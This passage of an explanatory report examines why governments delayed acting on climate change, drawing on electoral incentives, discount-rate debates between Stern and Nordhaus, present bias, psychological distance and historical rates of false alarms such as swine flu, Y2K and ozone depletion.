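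In July 1997, five months before the Kyoto Protocol was adopted, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution against signing any treaty that required emissions cuts from industrialised countries unless developing countries took on commitments in the same period. Its sponsors were Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. The resolution had no legal force, but the Senate has to approve treaties by a two-thirds majority. The Clinton administration signed the protocol in 1998 and never submitted it to the Senate.

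The senators had a point. China now produces 32% of the world's fossil CO2 and the United States 13%, so a treaty that never limited China's emissions could not have worked for long. But the United States was the largest emitter at the time, and it had ratified the 1992 convention, in which rich countries agreed to go first because they had caused most of the problem and could better afford to act.

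The Kyoto Protocol was weak even for countries that joined it. Canada promised to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, but by 2008 they had risen to 24% above it. The government withdrew from the protocol in 2011 and faced no penalty.

But some countries have cut emissions more than the theory predicts. The European Union had cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 35% below 1990 levels by 2024, according to ProClim's *GHG emissions of all world countries*, while the world total reached a record. CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026) lists 40 economies that significantly reduced their fossil CO2 emissions between 2016 and 2025 while growing, up from 22 in the previous decade. These countries produce 26% of the world's fossil emissions. None of them could be sure that others would follow. Governments had also solved a similar problem when they agreed to limit the chemicals that destroy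 the ozone layer.

### Electoral incentives

Politicians who cut emissions also face a problem at home, because they may leave office long before anyone benefits. Hardly any data directly link votes to emission cuts made decades earlier, but natural disasters are a close comparison. A government can spend money before a flood to limit the damage, or afterwards to help the victims.

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, studied how US voters respond to federal spending on disaster relief and preparedness. They collected data on spending, disaster damage and presidential election results in the country's roughly 3,100 counties for the five elections from 1988 to 2004. They estimated how the share of the vote for the president's party changed with each kind of spending over the three years before an election.

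Healy and Malhotra compared each county with itself over time, because comparing different counties would mislead. Florida, for example, has more hurricanes than Ohio and also votes differently. The researchers also removed the effect of national swings in each election, and they controlled for the size of the damage to separate voters' reaction to the spending from their reaction to the disaster.

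Doubling relief payments before an election raised the vote share of the president's party by about half a percentage point on average. The effect of preparedness spending was statistically indistinguishable from zero, even when the researchers left out each election in turn.

Preparedness was nevertheless the better use of money. The researchers compared damage with preparedness spending in the two preceding election cycles and found that 1% more spending went with about 0.1% less damage. Annual damage averaged $16.5 billion and preparedness spending only $195 million, so a 0.1% reduction in damage saves more than a 1% increase in spending costs. They estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevents about $15 of future damage, more than $7 of it within a single election cycle. The government spent $3.05 billion a year on relief, roughly 16 times as much as on preparedness. For every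 dollar of relief, it spent 28 cents on preparedness before the 1988 election and 5 cents before the 2004 election.

Some of the link between disaster relief and votes may exist because politicians direct relief to places where it helps them. Healy and Malhotra cite earlier work suggesting that politics, not need, drove nearly half of federal disaster relief payments. It is harder to explain the finding that voters ignored preparedness spending this way, since politicians are unlikely to deliberately direct that money to hostile counties.

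Healy and Malhotra suggest several reasons why voters reward spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness. People receive relief directly, as a cheque, but share a flood barrier with everyone else. The barrier may not be needed until after the president who paid for it has left office, and nobody can see the damage it prevented. These reasons apply more strongly to emission cuts, because the benefits take decades and go largely to people in other countries. Applying the result to climate policy is still an argument by analogy, and the analogy fits sea walls and flood defences better than a carbon tax.

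Voters may also be less short-sighted than the result suggests. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes later research that found opposition to such spending came mainly from a lack of information about its advantages over relief, not from a lack of experience with disasters. If so, politicians could win some support by explaining what preparation saves. That would be harder for emissions cuts, because no single country can promise its voters a particular result.

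### Uncertainty as a reason to wait

In 2000, Raymond not only doubted the cause of the warming but also argued that scientists did not understand the climate well enough to make reasonable predictions or "justify drastic measures". In March 2001, President George W. Bush wrote to four senators that he would not regulate CO2 from power plants, citing the incomplete state of scientific knowledge. In the same letter, he opposed the Kyoto Protocol, saying it exempted most of the world and would harm the US economy.

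Waiting for better information makes sense when it will arrive soon and any harm done during the wait can be undone, but neither was true of climate change. The IPCC did not substantially narrow the Charney group's range for the warming from doubled CO2 until 2021, and CO2 emitted during the wait stays in the air for centuries.

Uncertainty can also make action more urgent. Suppose the damage grows with the square of the warming, so that each additional degree does more harm than the last. If scientists are certain of 3°C, the damage is 3² = 9 units. If they think 1.5°C and 4.5°C are equally likely, the average warming is still 3°C, but the expected damage is (2.25 + 20.25) ÷ 2 = 11.25 units, a quarter more. A wide range is then a reason to spend more on prevention, unless waiting would quickly narrow the range.

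The Bush administration's response to a scientific review is a rough test of whether doubt was the real obstacle to climate policy. The administration asked the National Academy of Sciences to review climate science, and in June 2001 the academy's panel confirmed that greenhouse gases from human activity were warming the planet, but stressed that natural variation might explain some of the change. Days later Bush repeated his rejection of the Kyoto Protocol. He still mentioned the uncertainties, but his objections to the cost and to the exemption of China and India did not depend on them. This supports Bazerman's suspicion that professed doubts about the science were partly political cover.

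### Cost and the lack of cheap substitutes

Fossil fuels supplied most of the world's energy in 1990, and replacing them would have been expensive. Golomb is right that solar panels worked by then, but they cost far too much to compete with coal. Even in 2009, electricity from a new large solar plant in the United States cost about three times as much as electricity from a new coal plant, according to estimates by the investment bank Lazard.

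Governments had some low-carbon options. France built enough nuclear reactors in the 1970s and 1980s to supply about three-quarters of its electricity by 1990. It did so for energy security, not the climate, which suggests that governments would pay for low-carbon electricity when they wanted it for another reason. But reactors could not replace petrol in cars, and many countries had neither the money nor the public support to build them.

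The oil shock of 2026 shows that governments are still reluctant to let fossil fuel become more expensive. CSIRO notes that the governments of India and Japan control road-fuel prices, so the closure of the Strait of Hormuz did not reduce emissions from road transport in India and had no direct effect on them in Japan. Some European countries also acted to hold prices down, despite having some of the world's strictest climate targets. A tax that raised prices by the same amount would have been at least as unpopular.

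Solar power is the clearest case of policy changing the costs. In 2000 Germany guaranteed anyone who installed solar panels a fixed, above-market price for their electricity for 20 years. Other European countries copied the idea, and Chinese manufacturers built large factories, with state support, to meet the demand. The price of panels has fallen by about a fifth each time the world's total installed capacity doubles. Lazard estimated that electricity from a new solar plant in 2019 cost less than half as much as electricity from a new coal plant.

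German households paid heavily for the country's solar subsidies. In the early years, the emissions prevented in Germany did not by themselves justify the cost, but the subsidies helped to make solar power cheap for everyone. Countries that had waited could then buy cheap panels without having paid for the early production that lowered the price. Research spending alone might eventually have lowered it too, but panels became cheap as factories made more of them, and the early buyers needed subsidies.

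The Global Carbon Project estimates that solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now meet two-thirds of the growth in global energy demand. Half of the emissions they avoid are in China, whose lack of an emissions target had worried the US Senate.

### Ignorance, disinformation or reluctance?

Ignorance explains little of the delay after 1988. It better explains the earlier years, although even then governments had been warned and lacked clear advice to cut emissions. An official who did nothing in 1983 was following the advice of the National Academy's committee. The lag in policy is therefore best dated from around 1990, when governments had the IPCC's projections and soon afterwards set a goal of their own.

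Disinformation is a better-supported explanation. Exxon's leaders cast doubt on conclusions that their own scientists shared, and other companies paid for campaigns to do the same. But doubt about the science cannot be the main cause everywhere. Canada's government accepted the science, ratified Kyoto and still missed its target by a wide margin. In the U.S. Senate, members who wanted climate action voted for the Byrd-Hagel resolution alongside members who did not. No one has shown how much sooner the United States would have acted without the campaigns. The difference could be years or very little time.

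Reluctance to pay fits more of the record than any other explanation. It was present before the campaigns began and in countries where they had little influence, and it continued after the 2001 review of the science. For one government facing an election, with expensive alternatives and no assurance that other countries would act, doing little was often the sensible choice. For the world as a whole, it was a mistake if the warming costs more than the cuts would have, as most economists who study the question now believe. That calculation depends partly on how much weight future generations are given, but a government could care a great deal about them and still hold back because other countries might not join in.

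Reluctance to cut emissions also became harder to justify over time. In 1990 nobody knew how cheap solar power would become, and a government could honestly expect large cuts to be ruinous. By the 2010s dozens of economies were growing while their emissions fell. Companies and politicians who still called action unaffordable were relying on outdated costs, which had fallen partly because other governments had acted despite the same argument.

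The slowdown in emissions growth is further evidence that cost mattered more than knowledge. Better projections are unlikely to have caused the slowdown, because the central estimate of warming from doubled CO2 has not changed since the Charney report. Cheaper substitutes for fossil fuels are a more plausible cause, though slower growth in China's heavy industry and a fall in emissions from deforestation also contributed.

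## Why do distant harms weigh so little in decisions?

A government can have a sound projection and an affordable remedy and still decide that a harm is too far off to be worth preventing. Economists make that judgement explicitly, by reducing future costs at a stated discount rate. Most other people make it without calculating, and psychologists have several theories about how.

### The Ramsey rule

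Economists usually start from a formula named after Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician who studied saving in the 1920s:

r = δ + ηg

- r is the discount rate, in per cent a year.
- δ (delta) is the *rate of pure time preference*: how much less people's wellbeing counts for each year it lies in the future. If δ is zero, a good life in 2126 matters as much as one today.
- g is the yearly growth of consumption per person.
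- η (eta) measures how fast an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, a dollar does half as much good for someone twice as rich. If η is 2, it does a quarter as much.

The rule therefore includes two separate reasons to discount, impatience and the expectation that future people will be richer. If consumption grows by 2% a year, people will be about seven times richer in a century, and with an η of 2 an extra dollar will do them about a fiftieth of the good it does now. Someone who gives full weight to their great-grandchildren's wellbeing can therefore still discount money that will go to them, because they expect them to be richer.

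### Stern against Nordhaus

In 2006 the economist Nicholas Stern published a review for the British government that called for deep, early cuts in emissions. Most economists who had studied the question favoured modest cuts that would deepen over the decades. William Nordhaus of Yale, who later won a Nobel prize for building climate change into models of economic growth, was one of them. Nordhaus (2006), in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, argued that Stern's conclusions depended decisively on a near-zero discount rate.

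The table applies Stern's and Nordhaus's values to a loss of $1 trillion. The middle row combines Stern's δ with Nordhaus's other values.

| | δ | η | g | r | Loss in 5 years, valued today | Loss in 100 years, valued today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $933 billion | $249 billion |
| Nordhaus with Stern's δ | 0.1% | 2 | 2% | 4.1% | $818 billion | $18 billion |
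| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | $765 billion | $4.7 billion |

A loss a century away has a present value 53 times as large at Stern's discount rate as at Nordhaus's, but for a loss five years away the ratio is about 1.2. Their disagreement therefore matters much less for harms expected within a few years, and some forecasters expect harms from AI that soon.

The middle row shows that fairness between generations explains only part of the gap. Adopting Stern's δ raises Nordhaus's figure from $4.7 billion to $18 billion, and the rest of the gap comes from η and g. Most of the disagreement is about how rich future people will be and how much that should reduce the weight given to harms they suffer.

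Climate damage may also grow with the economy. In *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (2007), the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman examined that case by asking whether it is worth giving up 1% of GDP now to avoid losing 5% of GDP in a hundred years. With Stern's values, the benefit is 4.5 times the cost. With a δ of 2%, an η of 2 and growth of 2%, which Weitzman thought most economists would find reasonable, the benefit is about a tenth of the cost.

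Stern argues on ethical grounds that a person's date of birth is no reason to count their suffering for less, so δ should be close to zero. He set it at 0.1% rather than zero only to allow for the chance that a catastrophe leaves no future people to benefit. Ramsey took the same view in 1928, calling the discounting of later enjoyments "ethically indefensible".

Nordhaus argues that the discount rate should reflect how people actually save and invest. If investments return 5.5% a year, $4.7 billion invested today would grow to $1 trillion in a century. Spending more than that today to prevent a $1 trillion loss a century from now would leave future people worse off than putting the same money in a fund for them. The argument's weakness is that nobody has set up such a fund. If a government rejects emissions cuts and spends the money on people alive today, future people get neither the cuts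 nor the fund.

Weitzman had a different objection to Stern. An ideally consistent saver would save a share of income equal to (r − δ) ÷ ηr. With Stern's δ of almost zero and η of 1, the share is nearly 100% whatever the interest rate, and nobody saves that much. With Weitzman's own values it is a third. This is a strong objection to Stern's pair of values, but it does little to undermine treating generations equally, because a δ of zero and an η of 3 also give a saving rate of a third, with a discount rate of 6%.

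Others have defended a positive δ on moral grounds. Beckerman and Hepburn (2007), in *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review*, pointed to a tradition going back to David Hume in which people may properly care more about those close to them. They thought this view was closer to what the public believes than Stern's impartiality. But it justifies a parent's preference for their own child better than it justifies a government's indifference to strangers, and much of the harm from one country's emissions falls on strangers in other countries.

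The market also offers more than one rate. Weitzman put the long-run return on safe government debt at about 1% a year and the return on shares at about 7%. An investment that pays off mainly in good times should earn the higher rate, because it delivers money when people least need it. Climate policy might bring some of its benefits in bad times, by protecting farmland and coasts. Weitzman calculated that if its benefits are half tied to the wider economy, the right rate for a century ahead is 1.7%, which is close to Stern's figure and comes from market data. Stern (2013) likewise argued in *Ethics, Equity and the Economics of Climate Change* that critics had overlooked problems with market information and given too little attention to how large the damage could be.

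### Uncertainty about the rate

Suppose an official thinks Stern and Nordhaus are equally likely to be right about the discount rate. Weitzman showed that the official should average the present values, not the rates. The present values of the $1 trillion loss are $249 billion and $4.7 billion, which average $127 billion and correspond to a rate of about 2.1%. Averaging the rates instead gives 3.45%, which reduces the present value to $34 billion.

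The lower rate largely determines the result because the higher one shrinks its half of the calculation to almost nothing. This effect grows with time, so uncertainty about the rate is a reason to use lower rates for more distant years. The argument assumes that the true rate stays the same for the whole century. If it varied independently from year to year, the ups and downs would mostly cancel.

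### Catastrophic tails

Weitzman's more radical argument was that discounting might not be the main issue. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) is about outcomes so extreme that nobody has experienced them. When data are scarce, the probability of such outcomes shrinks only slowly as they get worse, which statisticians call a *fat tail*.

An example shows why the speed matters. If consumption falls to a half, then a quarter, then an eighth of today's level, an η of 2 makes an extra dollar four times as valuable at each step.

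- If each step is eight times less likely than the one before, it adds half as much to the expected value of an extra dollar, and the total settles at a finite number.
- If each step is only half as likely as the one before, it adds twice as much, and the total grows without limit.

Weitzman proved that under certain assumptions the total is infinite, a result he called the *dismal theorem*. To get a usable answer, he capped it using something like the value governments put on saving a life, applied to civilisation as a whole. Spending on climate policy then resembles buying insurance, and the decision depends more on the size of the worst case than on the discount rate. From 22 studies in the IPCC's 2007 report, and an allowance for extra greenhouse gases from thawing soils, he guessed that doubling CO2 had a 5% chance of eventually causing more than 10°C of warming and a 1% chance of causing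 more than 20°C. He described these figures as "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

Nordhaus (2010) disputed the theorem's assumptions in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*. If losing all consumption were infinitely bad, he argued, society should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance that it would hit, and no society would do that. He also objected that the theorem doesn't include policies, so an unlimited expected loss doesn't show that cutting emissions would reduce the loss by more than the cuts cost.

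Nordhaus also tested whether the tails were fat enough to make the total infinite. He argued that Weitzman should have combined the evidence from the 22 studies instead of averaging their upper limits. Nordhaus used 400,000 years of ice-core data to argue that doubling CO2 could not cause more than about 12°C of warming. He then examined falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Severe falls were common, but the worst were rare enough that the total would be infinite only if η were at least 4, which he thought unrealistically high.

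This last test is closer than it looks, because Nordhaus's own estimate of the tail was fatter for falls of more than 70%. There the threshold drops to about 3.4, with a wide margin of error, and Weitzman considered values of η up to 4 plausible. The climate evidence, however, has moved towards Nordhaus. In 2021 the IPCC judged that doubling CO2 would very likely cause 2 to 5°C of warming, which makes Weitzman's figures look too high.

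The infinite result no longer holds after Nordhaus's criticism, because any limit on how bad the worst case can be makes the result finite. There is still a case for paying extra to avoid a catastrophe. Nordhaus accepted that tail events are sometimes extremely important, and claimed only that nobody had yet found the "loaded gun" that would make them override everything else.

### Where expert opinion stands

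Economists are now closer to Stern's rate than to Nordhaus's. *Discounting Disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) surveyed about 200 experts on the rate that governments should use for safe projects. The median answer was 2%, which more than three-quarters of them found acceptable. They agreed more on the rate than on the reasons for it, since most did not follow the simple Ramsey rule.

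Practice in Britain is moving the same way. HM Treasury has told departments to use 3.5%, falling to 3% after 30 years and 2.5% after 75. In an independent review that the Treasury commissioned, Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, recommended starting at 3%, made up of a 2% safe rate and 1% for risk. Their version of the Ramsey rule has an extra term:

0.5% + (1.25 × 1.5%) − 0.5% = 1.875%

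The final 0.5% is a deduction for rare economic disasters, because the prospect of one makes saving for the future more valuable. Freeman and Groom compared the result with bond yields, their own survey and other countries' rules, and settled on 2%.

They also recommended a much lower rate, 1.5% falling to 0.75%, for projects that insure society against severe shocks, such as preparing for pandemics or preventing the largest terrorist attacks. A $1 trillion loss in 100 years is worth about $51 billion today under the Treasury's existing rates, about $78 billion under the proposed standard rates, and about $340 billion under the insurance rates, which is more than Stern's figure. A department would have to persuade the Treasury that its project qualifies, so the old argument could largely return as a dispute about what counts as insurance.

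Official discount rates can differ widely from expert opinion. In the United States, the Biden administration adopted a 2% rate in 2023, but in 2025 the Trump administration restored older guidance that uses 3% and 7%. At 7%, the $1 trillion loss is worth a little over $1 billion today.

### Present bias

*Present bias* is an extra discount on everything that isn't happening now, on top of any steady yearly rate. It would make people keep putting off something they think is worth doing, which none of these rates would do.

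The council's leaking dam might cost £10 million to repair, with benefits worth £12 million. Suppose present bias makes the members count anything in the future at 70% of its value. If they consider doing the repair next year, they count the cost as £7 million and the benefits as £8.4 million, so the repair looks worthwhile. If they consider doing it today, they count the full £10 million cost but still only £8.4 million of benefits, which still lie in the future, so they postpone it. Next year they face the same choice and postpone it again.

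Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015), in *Working over Time*, tested this with students at Berkeley. The students chose in advance how to divide dull tasks, such as transcribing blurred Greek letters, between two working days a week apart, then chose again when the first day arrived. On that day they gave themselves about 9% less work than they had planned. When the same researchers offered choices between sums of money on different dates, they found hardly any present bias.

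Present bias has held up in later research, but it is smaller than early accounts suggested. Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2021) pooled 220 estimates from 28 papers that used this kind of method. They found present bias on average, but the estimates varied widely between studies, and there was some sign that researchers had been more likely to report results that showed it.

Present bias explains delay better than it explains indifference to the far future. A council with this bias might give a future flood 30% less weight than one today, whether it comes in 2050 or 2100. The bias is consistent with governments setting ambitious targets for later decades and missing the ones due now, although electoral incentives would produce the same pattern even if politicians had no such bias.

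### Psychological distance

Another theory is that people neglect climate change because it feels far off in time and place, uncertain, and likely to happen to somebody else. Spence, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2012), in *The Psychological Distance of Climate Change*, examined this with a nationally representative survey of about 1,800 people in Britain. Respondents who saw climate change as closer were generally more concerned about it. But those who expected serious effects on developing countries were also more willing to act, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that distance makes people care less.

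A survey like this cannot show whether seeing a threat as close makes people worry, because worried people may come to see a threat as close. Experiments are a better test, and their results have been disappointing. Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) ran a trial with 59,440 people in 63 countries that compared 11 ways of encouraging action on climate change. Making climate change feel closer strengthened belief in it more than any other method did, but by only 2.3%. None of the 11 methods got people to do more of a tedious task that got real trees planted.

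Van Valkengoed, Perlaviciute and Steg (2023) also questioned the premise that people see climate change as distant. They reviewed the evidence in *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* and concluded that most people already see it as happening now and nearby. Distance may have mattered more in 1990, when signs of climate change were less visible, but no one ran these surveys then.

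### The finite pool of worry

People may also have a limited capacity for worry, so that a new fear pushes out an old one. Psychologists call this the *finite pool of worry*. In an early study from 2004, James W. Hansen (not the NASA climate scientist), Sabine Marx and Elke Weber found that farmers in the Argentine Pampas who became more worried about the climate after a forecast of dry weather became less worried about politics, although the political situation had not changed.

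The COVID-19 pandemic provided a much larger test. Evensen and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and June 2020. If people's pool of worry were finite, the pandemic should have reduced their concern about climate change, but they found little sign of this. Respondents rated climate change as a bigger threat than COVID-19.

Sisco and colleagues (2023) offered a way to reconcile these results. They found that as people paid more attention to the pandemic, they paid less to climate change, but without a matching drop in their worry about it. The loss of attention may matter more for a government, because a minister who still worries about a distant harm but has no time for it this year will not act on it.

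### When is discounting a mistake?

Giving little weight to a distant harm is defensible when the person deciding can give a reason for it and would accept the same reason in other cases. For example, someone who supports taxing today's rich to help the poor is being consistent if they discount future dollars because they expect future people to be much richer. Preferring one's own generation is harder to justify, but it is an ethical position, not an error of reasoning.

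One inconsistency is to discount a harm on the assumption that future people will be rich when the harm itself would make them poor. With Nordhaus's δ and η, a catastrophe that shrank consumption by 1% a year would give a discount rate of 1.5% − 2%, or −0.5%, so a loss in that future should count for more than the same loss today. An official who applies 5.5% to every scenario, including the worst one, ignores the fact that the rate depends on consumption growth.

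Repeatedly postponing action is also a mistake by the decider's own standards. Council members who vote every year to repair the dam next year have already accepted that the repair is worth its cost, so no discount rate can justify the delay.

One can also calculate the discount rate that a decision implies and ask whether anyone would defend it. Healy and Malhotra estimated that disaster preparedness repays its cost sevenfold within four years. A government that rejected this spending only because the benefits come later would have to discount the future by more than 60% a year.

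## How often are early warnings wrong, and do false alarms make people stop listening?

The tests above take the forecast as given, but a government might also hold back because warnings often prove wrong. The climate record can't show how often that happens. People pick climate change as an example because its warning came true. A set of such examples shows that officials sometimes ignore good warnings, but leaves out the bad warnings they were right to ignore.

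Suppose a government received 100 warnings in 1980 and ignored 80 of them, and 10 of those 80 came true. A historian of ignored warnings would write about the 10, and the officials would look foolish. But in 1980, a warning picked at random from the 80 had only a one-in-eight chance of coming true. As with the leaking dam, a one-in-eight danger may still be worth acting on.

The European Environment Agency ran into this problem with its 2001 report *Late lessons from early warnings*. Every case study described a warning that authorities had failed to act on. The editors had invited industry representatives to submit cases of needless precaution, but no suitable examples emerged.

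### Two attempts at a count

The closest thing to a fair sample is Edward Lawless's list of public alarms about technology between 1948 and 1971, which he compiled before scientists had settled many of them. Decades later, the sociologist Allan Mazur checked how 31 of them had turned out. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of Mazur's book of the same name, 18 were valid and 13 (about 42%) were not.

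All 31 warnings had become public controversies, so the sample lacks any that nobody noticed or disputed. Mazur found some early clues to which ones would hold up. Warnings that came from ordinary research at a recognised institution proved true more often than those from government agents or campaign groups. The amount of hype made no difference. These are only tendencies, though. Rachel Carson, for example, wrote as a journalist and citizen, and she was right in her 1962 book *Silent Spring* that the pesticide DDT was harming wildlife.

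The EEA's second attempt, published in 2013, reached a very different figure. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner collected 88 cases that somebody had called over-regulation and found four false positives. They counted a case as a false positive only if regulators had acted on a suspected risk and later science gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk did not exist.

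| How Hansen and Tickner sorted the cases | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Alarm that regulators never acted on | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could raise another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Swine flu, 1976 |

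The other three false positives were warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, US regulators' reluctance to allow food irradiation, and a 1971 decision to plant extra corn against a blight that did less damage than expected. Hansen and Tickner concluded that fear of false positives is "misplaced".

Their count can't support that conclusion. Most of the 88 cases came from a few books by critics of regulation, so 4 out of 88 measures how often those critics were right. Measuring how often precautionary regulations are mistaken would require a list of regulations that weren't chosen because someone thought they were bad.

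The definition also excludes wrong warnings that regulators rejected. In 1998 a study of 12 children suggested a link between the MMR vaccine and autism. Large studies found no link, but by then some British parents had stopped vaccinating their children. Hansen and Tickner leave this case out because health agencies went on recommending the vaccine. That makes sense for judging regulators, but anyone asking how often warnings are wrong would count it among the main examples. The excluded cases also include a real danger, the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured thousands of women.

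Hansen and Tickner also do not count unresolved cases as false alarms. In 1959 US officials warned that some cranberries carried traces of a weedkiller suspected of causing cancer. Mazur's reviewer calls this a false alarm, while Hansen and Tickner consider it unresolved. Seven of their 88 cases cite Mazur's book, and they accepted none of the seven as a false positive. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, also criticised their "real risk" category. He objected that they had treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as facts and had treated disputed statistical associations as proven causes.

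Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and published the whole list. Dropping the 32 unresolved cases and counting every unregulated alarm as wrong raises the false alarms from 4 in 88 to 15 in 56. Neither figure is a rate for warnings in general, because critics chose the cases. Mazur's 42% is a better guide, though it covers a small sample of health scares from one period.

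### Swine flu, 1976

In late January 1976 a new strain of flu made twelve soldiers ill at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one of them died. The virus resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. Scientists believed that major epidemics came about every eleven years, so one was due, and that every new strain had caused one. In March President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole population.

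About 40 million people received the swine flu vaccine before officials suspended the programme in December because of reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. The syndrome affected roughly one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. Swine flu did not reappear anywhere in the world that winter, even in countries that had vaccinated nobody, so the vaccine can't have stopped it.

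The decision to vaccinate was more reasonable than its outcome suggests. The 1968 pandemic had cost the United States $3.9 billion, so a $135 million programme that prevented a similar loss would pay for itself if the chance of a pandemic exceeded about 3.5%. Lawsuits and state spending raised the programme's cost to around $225 million, which raises the threshold to about 6%, or 12% if the vaccine prevented only half the loss.

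The weaker part of the decision was committing to vaccinate people at the same time as committing to make the vaccine. One member of the government's advisory committee suggested stockpiling doses until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. Committee members who discussed the idea during a break thought distribution would then take too long, and the minutes record no real debate. Vaccination began only in October. By then the southern hemisphere's winter had passed without an outbreak, evidence officials had lacked in March, but they went ahead with the plan.

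### Famine and the price of metals

The biologist Paul Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by declaring that the battle to feed humanity was over. He predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Famines in Bangladesh, Ethiopia and elsewhere killed perhaps a few million people that decade. New varieties of wheat and rice, with more fertiliser and irrigation, raised harvests faster than the population grew. Ehrlich can't claim that his warning prevented the disaster, because he had said that no emergency programme could.

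In 1980 the economist Julian Simon, who thought human ingenuity would keep resources plentiful, offered Ehrlich a bet. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, $200 worth of each. If the total price, adjusted for inflation, was higher after ten years, Simon would pay the difference, and if it was lower, Ehrlich would. By 1990 the world's population had grown by more than 800 million, but the price had fallen by over half, and Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

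The bet was a poor test of Ehrlich's larger claims. Metal prices swing with booms and recessions, and Ehrlich would have won over many other ten-year periods in the twentieth century. The prices of five metals also don't measure damage to the atmosphere, since the atmosphere is not bought or sold. Ehrlich's famine forecast is the more serious failure, because he gave a date and a number and attached no conditions.

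### Y2K and the prevention paradox

Early programmers saved memory by storing years as two digits, so a computer could mistake 2000 for 1900. By common estimates, governments and companies spent at least $300 billion worldwide finding and fixing the fault. On 1 January 2000 very little went wrong. The United States briefly lost the ability to process images from some spy satellites, and a hospital laboratory in Sheffield sent wrong Down's syndrome risk results to 154 pregnant women.

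Either the repairs worked or the danger had been small, and a quiet New Year fits both. Writers often call this the *prevention paradox*, because successful prevention removes the evidence that anyone needed it. (The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose coined the phrase for something else, that a measure can help a population greatly while doing little for each person in it.)

Comparing those who did little with those who did more helps separate the two explanations. Italy and South Korea started late and spent far less than the United States or Britain, and many small firms also made little effort, yet few of them had serious trouble. Critics such as the economist John Quiggin take this as evidence that much of the money was wasted. The comparison is imperfect because late starters used software that its makers had already repaired, and some relied less on old mainframe computers. The fault was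 also real, and in the 1990s some shops' card machines were already rejecting cards that expired in 2000.

The Y2K warnings were right that old billing and payroll systems needed repair, and the firms that fixed them probably avoided expensive problems. Predictions that aircraft would fall and power grids would fail had much less evidence behind them. Fixing minor systems only after they failed would have cost less and probably worked nearly as well.

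### Ozone: a warning that governments heeded

Ozone depletion is on Hansen and Tickner's list of 88 because a 1994 book by critics of environmental regulation treated it as exaggerated. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, threatened the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. CFCs are so stable that nothing in the lower atmosphere destroys them. They drift up until ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine, which then attacks ozone in two steps:

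- Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
- ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second step unchanged and can start again, so one atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules.

At that point nobody had measured any ozone loss. Manufacturers called the theory speculative, but American consumers began to avoid spray cans, and in 1978 the US government banned CFCs in most of them. The alarm then faded, and people who followed the US National Academy of Sciences' reports had good reason to worry less. The Academy estimated the eventual loss of ozone at about 7% in 1976 and 16.5% in 1979, but lowered its estimate to 5–9% in 1982 and 2–4% in 1984.

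In May 1985 Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that the ozone over their station each October was only about two-thirds as thick as in earlier decades. No model had predicted this. Chlorine turned out to react much faster on the icy clouds that form in the Antarctic winter, and the models had left this out. Molina and Rowland were right about the cause, but the harm came sooner and in a different place than anyone had calculated.

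In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol, committing them to halve their use of CFCs by 1999. Scientists had not yet shown what caused the Antarctic ozone hole, and Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, said the talks had set it aside for that reason. The hole probably had some influence on governments anyway, but its effect is clearer after the signing. Research flights over Antarctica tied the ozone loss to chlorine, DuPont announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, and in 1990 governments agreed to phase them out completely.

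Governments took 13 years to get from the first paper to a treaty with binding cuts, and several things made that easier than it was for climate. A few large chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, with DuPont alone making about a quarter, whereas almost everyone burns fossil fuel. Substitutes could be developed, though not for every use. DuPont had stopped looking for them in the early 1980s and resumed when regulation looked likely, so policy helped create the alternatives, as it later did with solar panels.

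The threat was also personal, because more ultraviolet light means more skin cancer. US officials calculated that cutting CFCs would save the country far more than it cost even if other countries did nothing, which removed the collective action problem that held back climate policy. To reduce any remaining temptation to stay out, the treaty restricted trade in CFCs with countries that did not join.

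Ozone also lacks the ambiguity of Y2K, because scientists can use the chemistry to calculate what the treaty prevented. In a 2009 NASA simulation in which CFC production kept growing by 3% a year, about two-thirds of the ozone layer was gone by 2065.

### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

Mazur warned that false alarms damage regulators' credibility and leave them less able to handle the next danger. Tornado warnings are a good test of this *cry-wolf effect*, because about three-quarters of US warnings are false alarms and the share varies from place to place.

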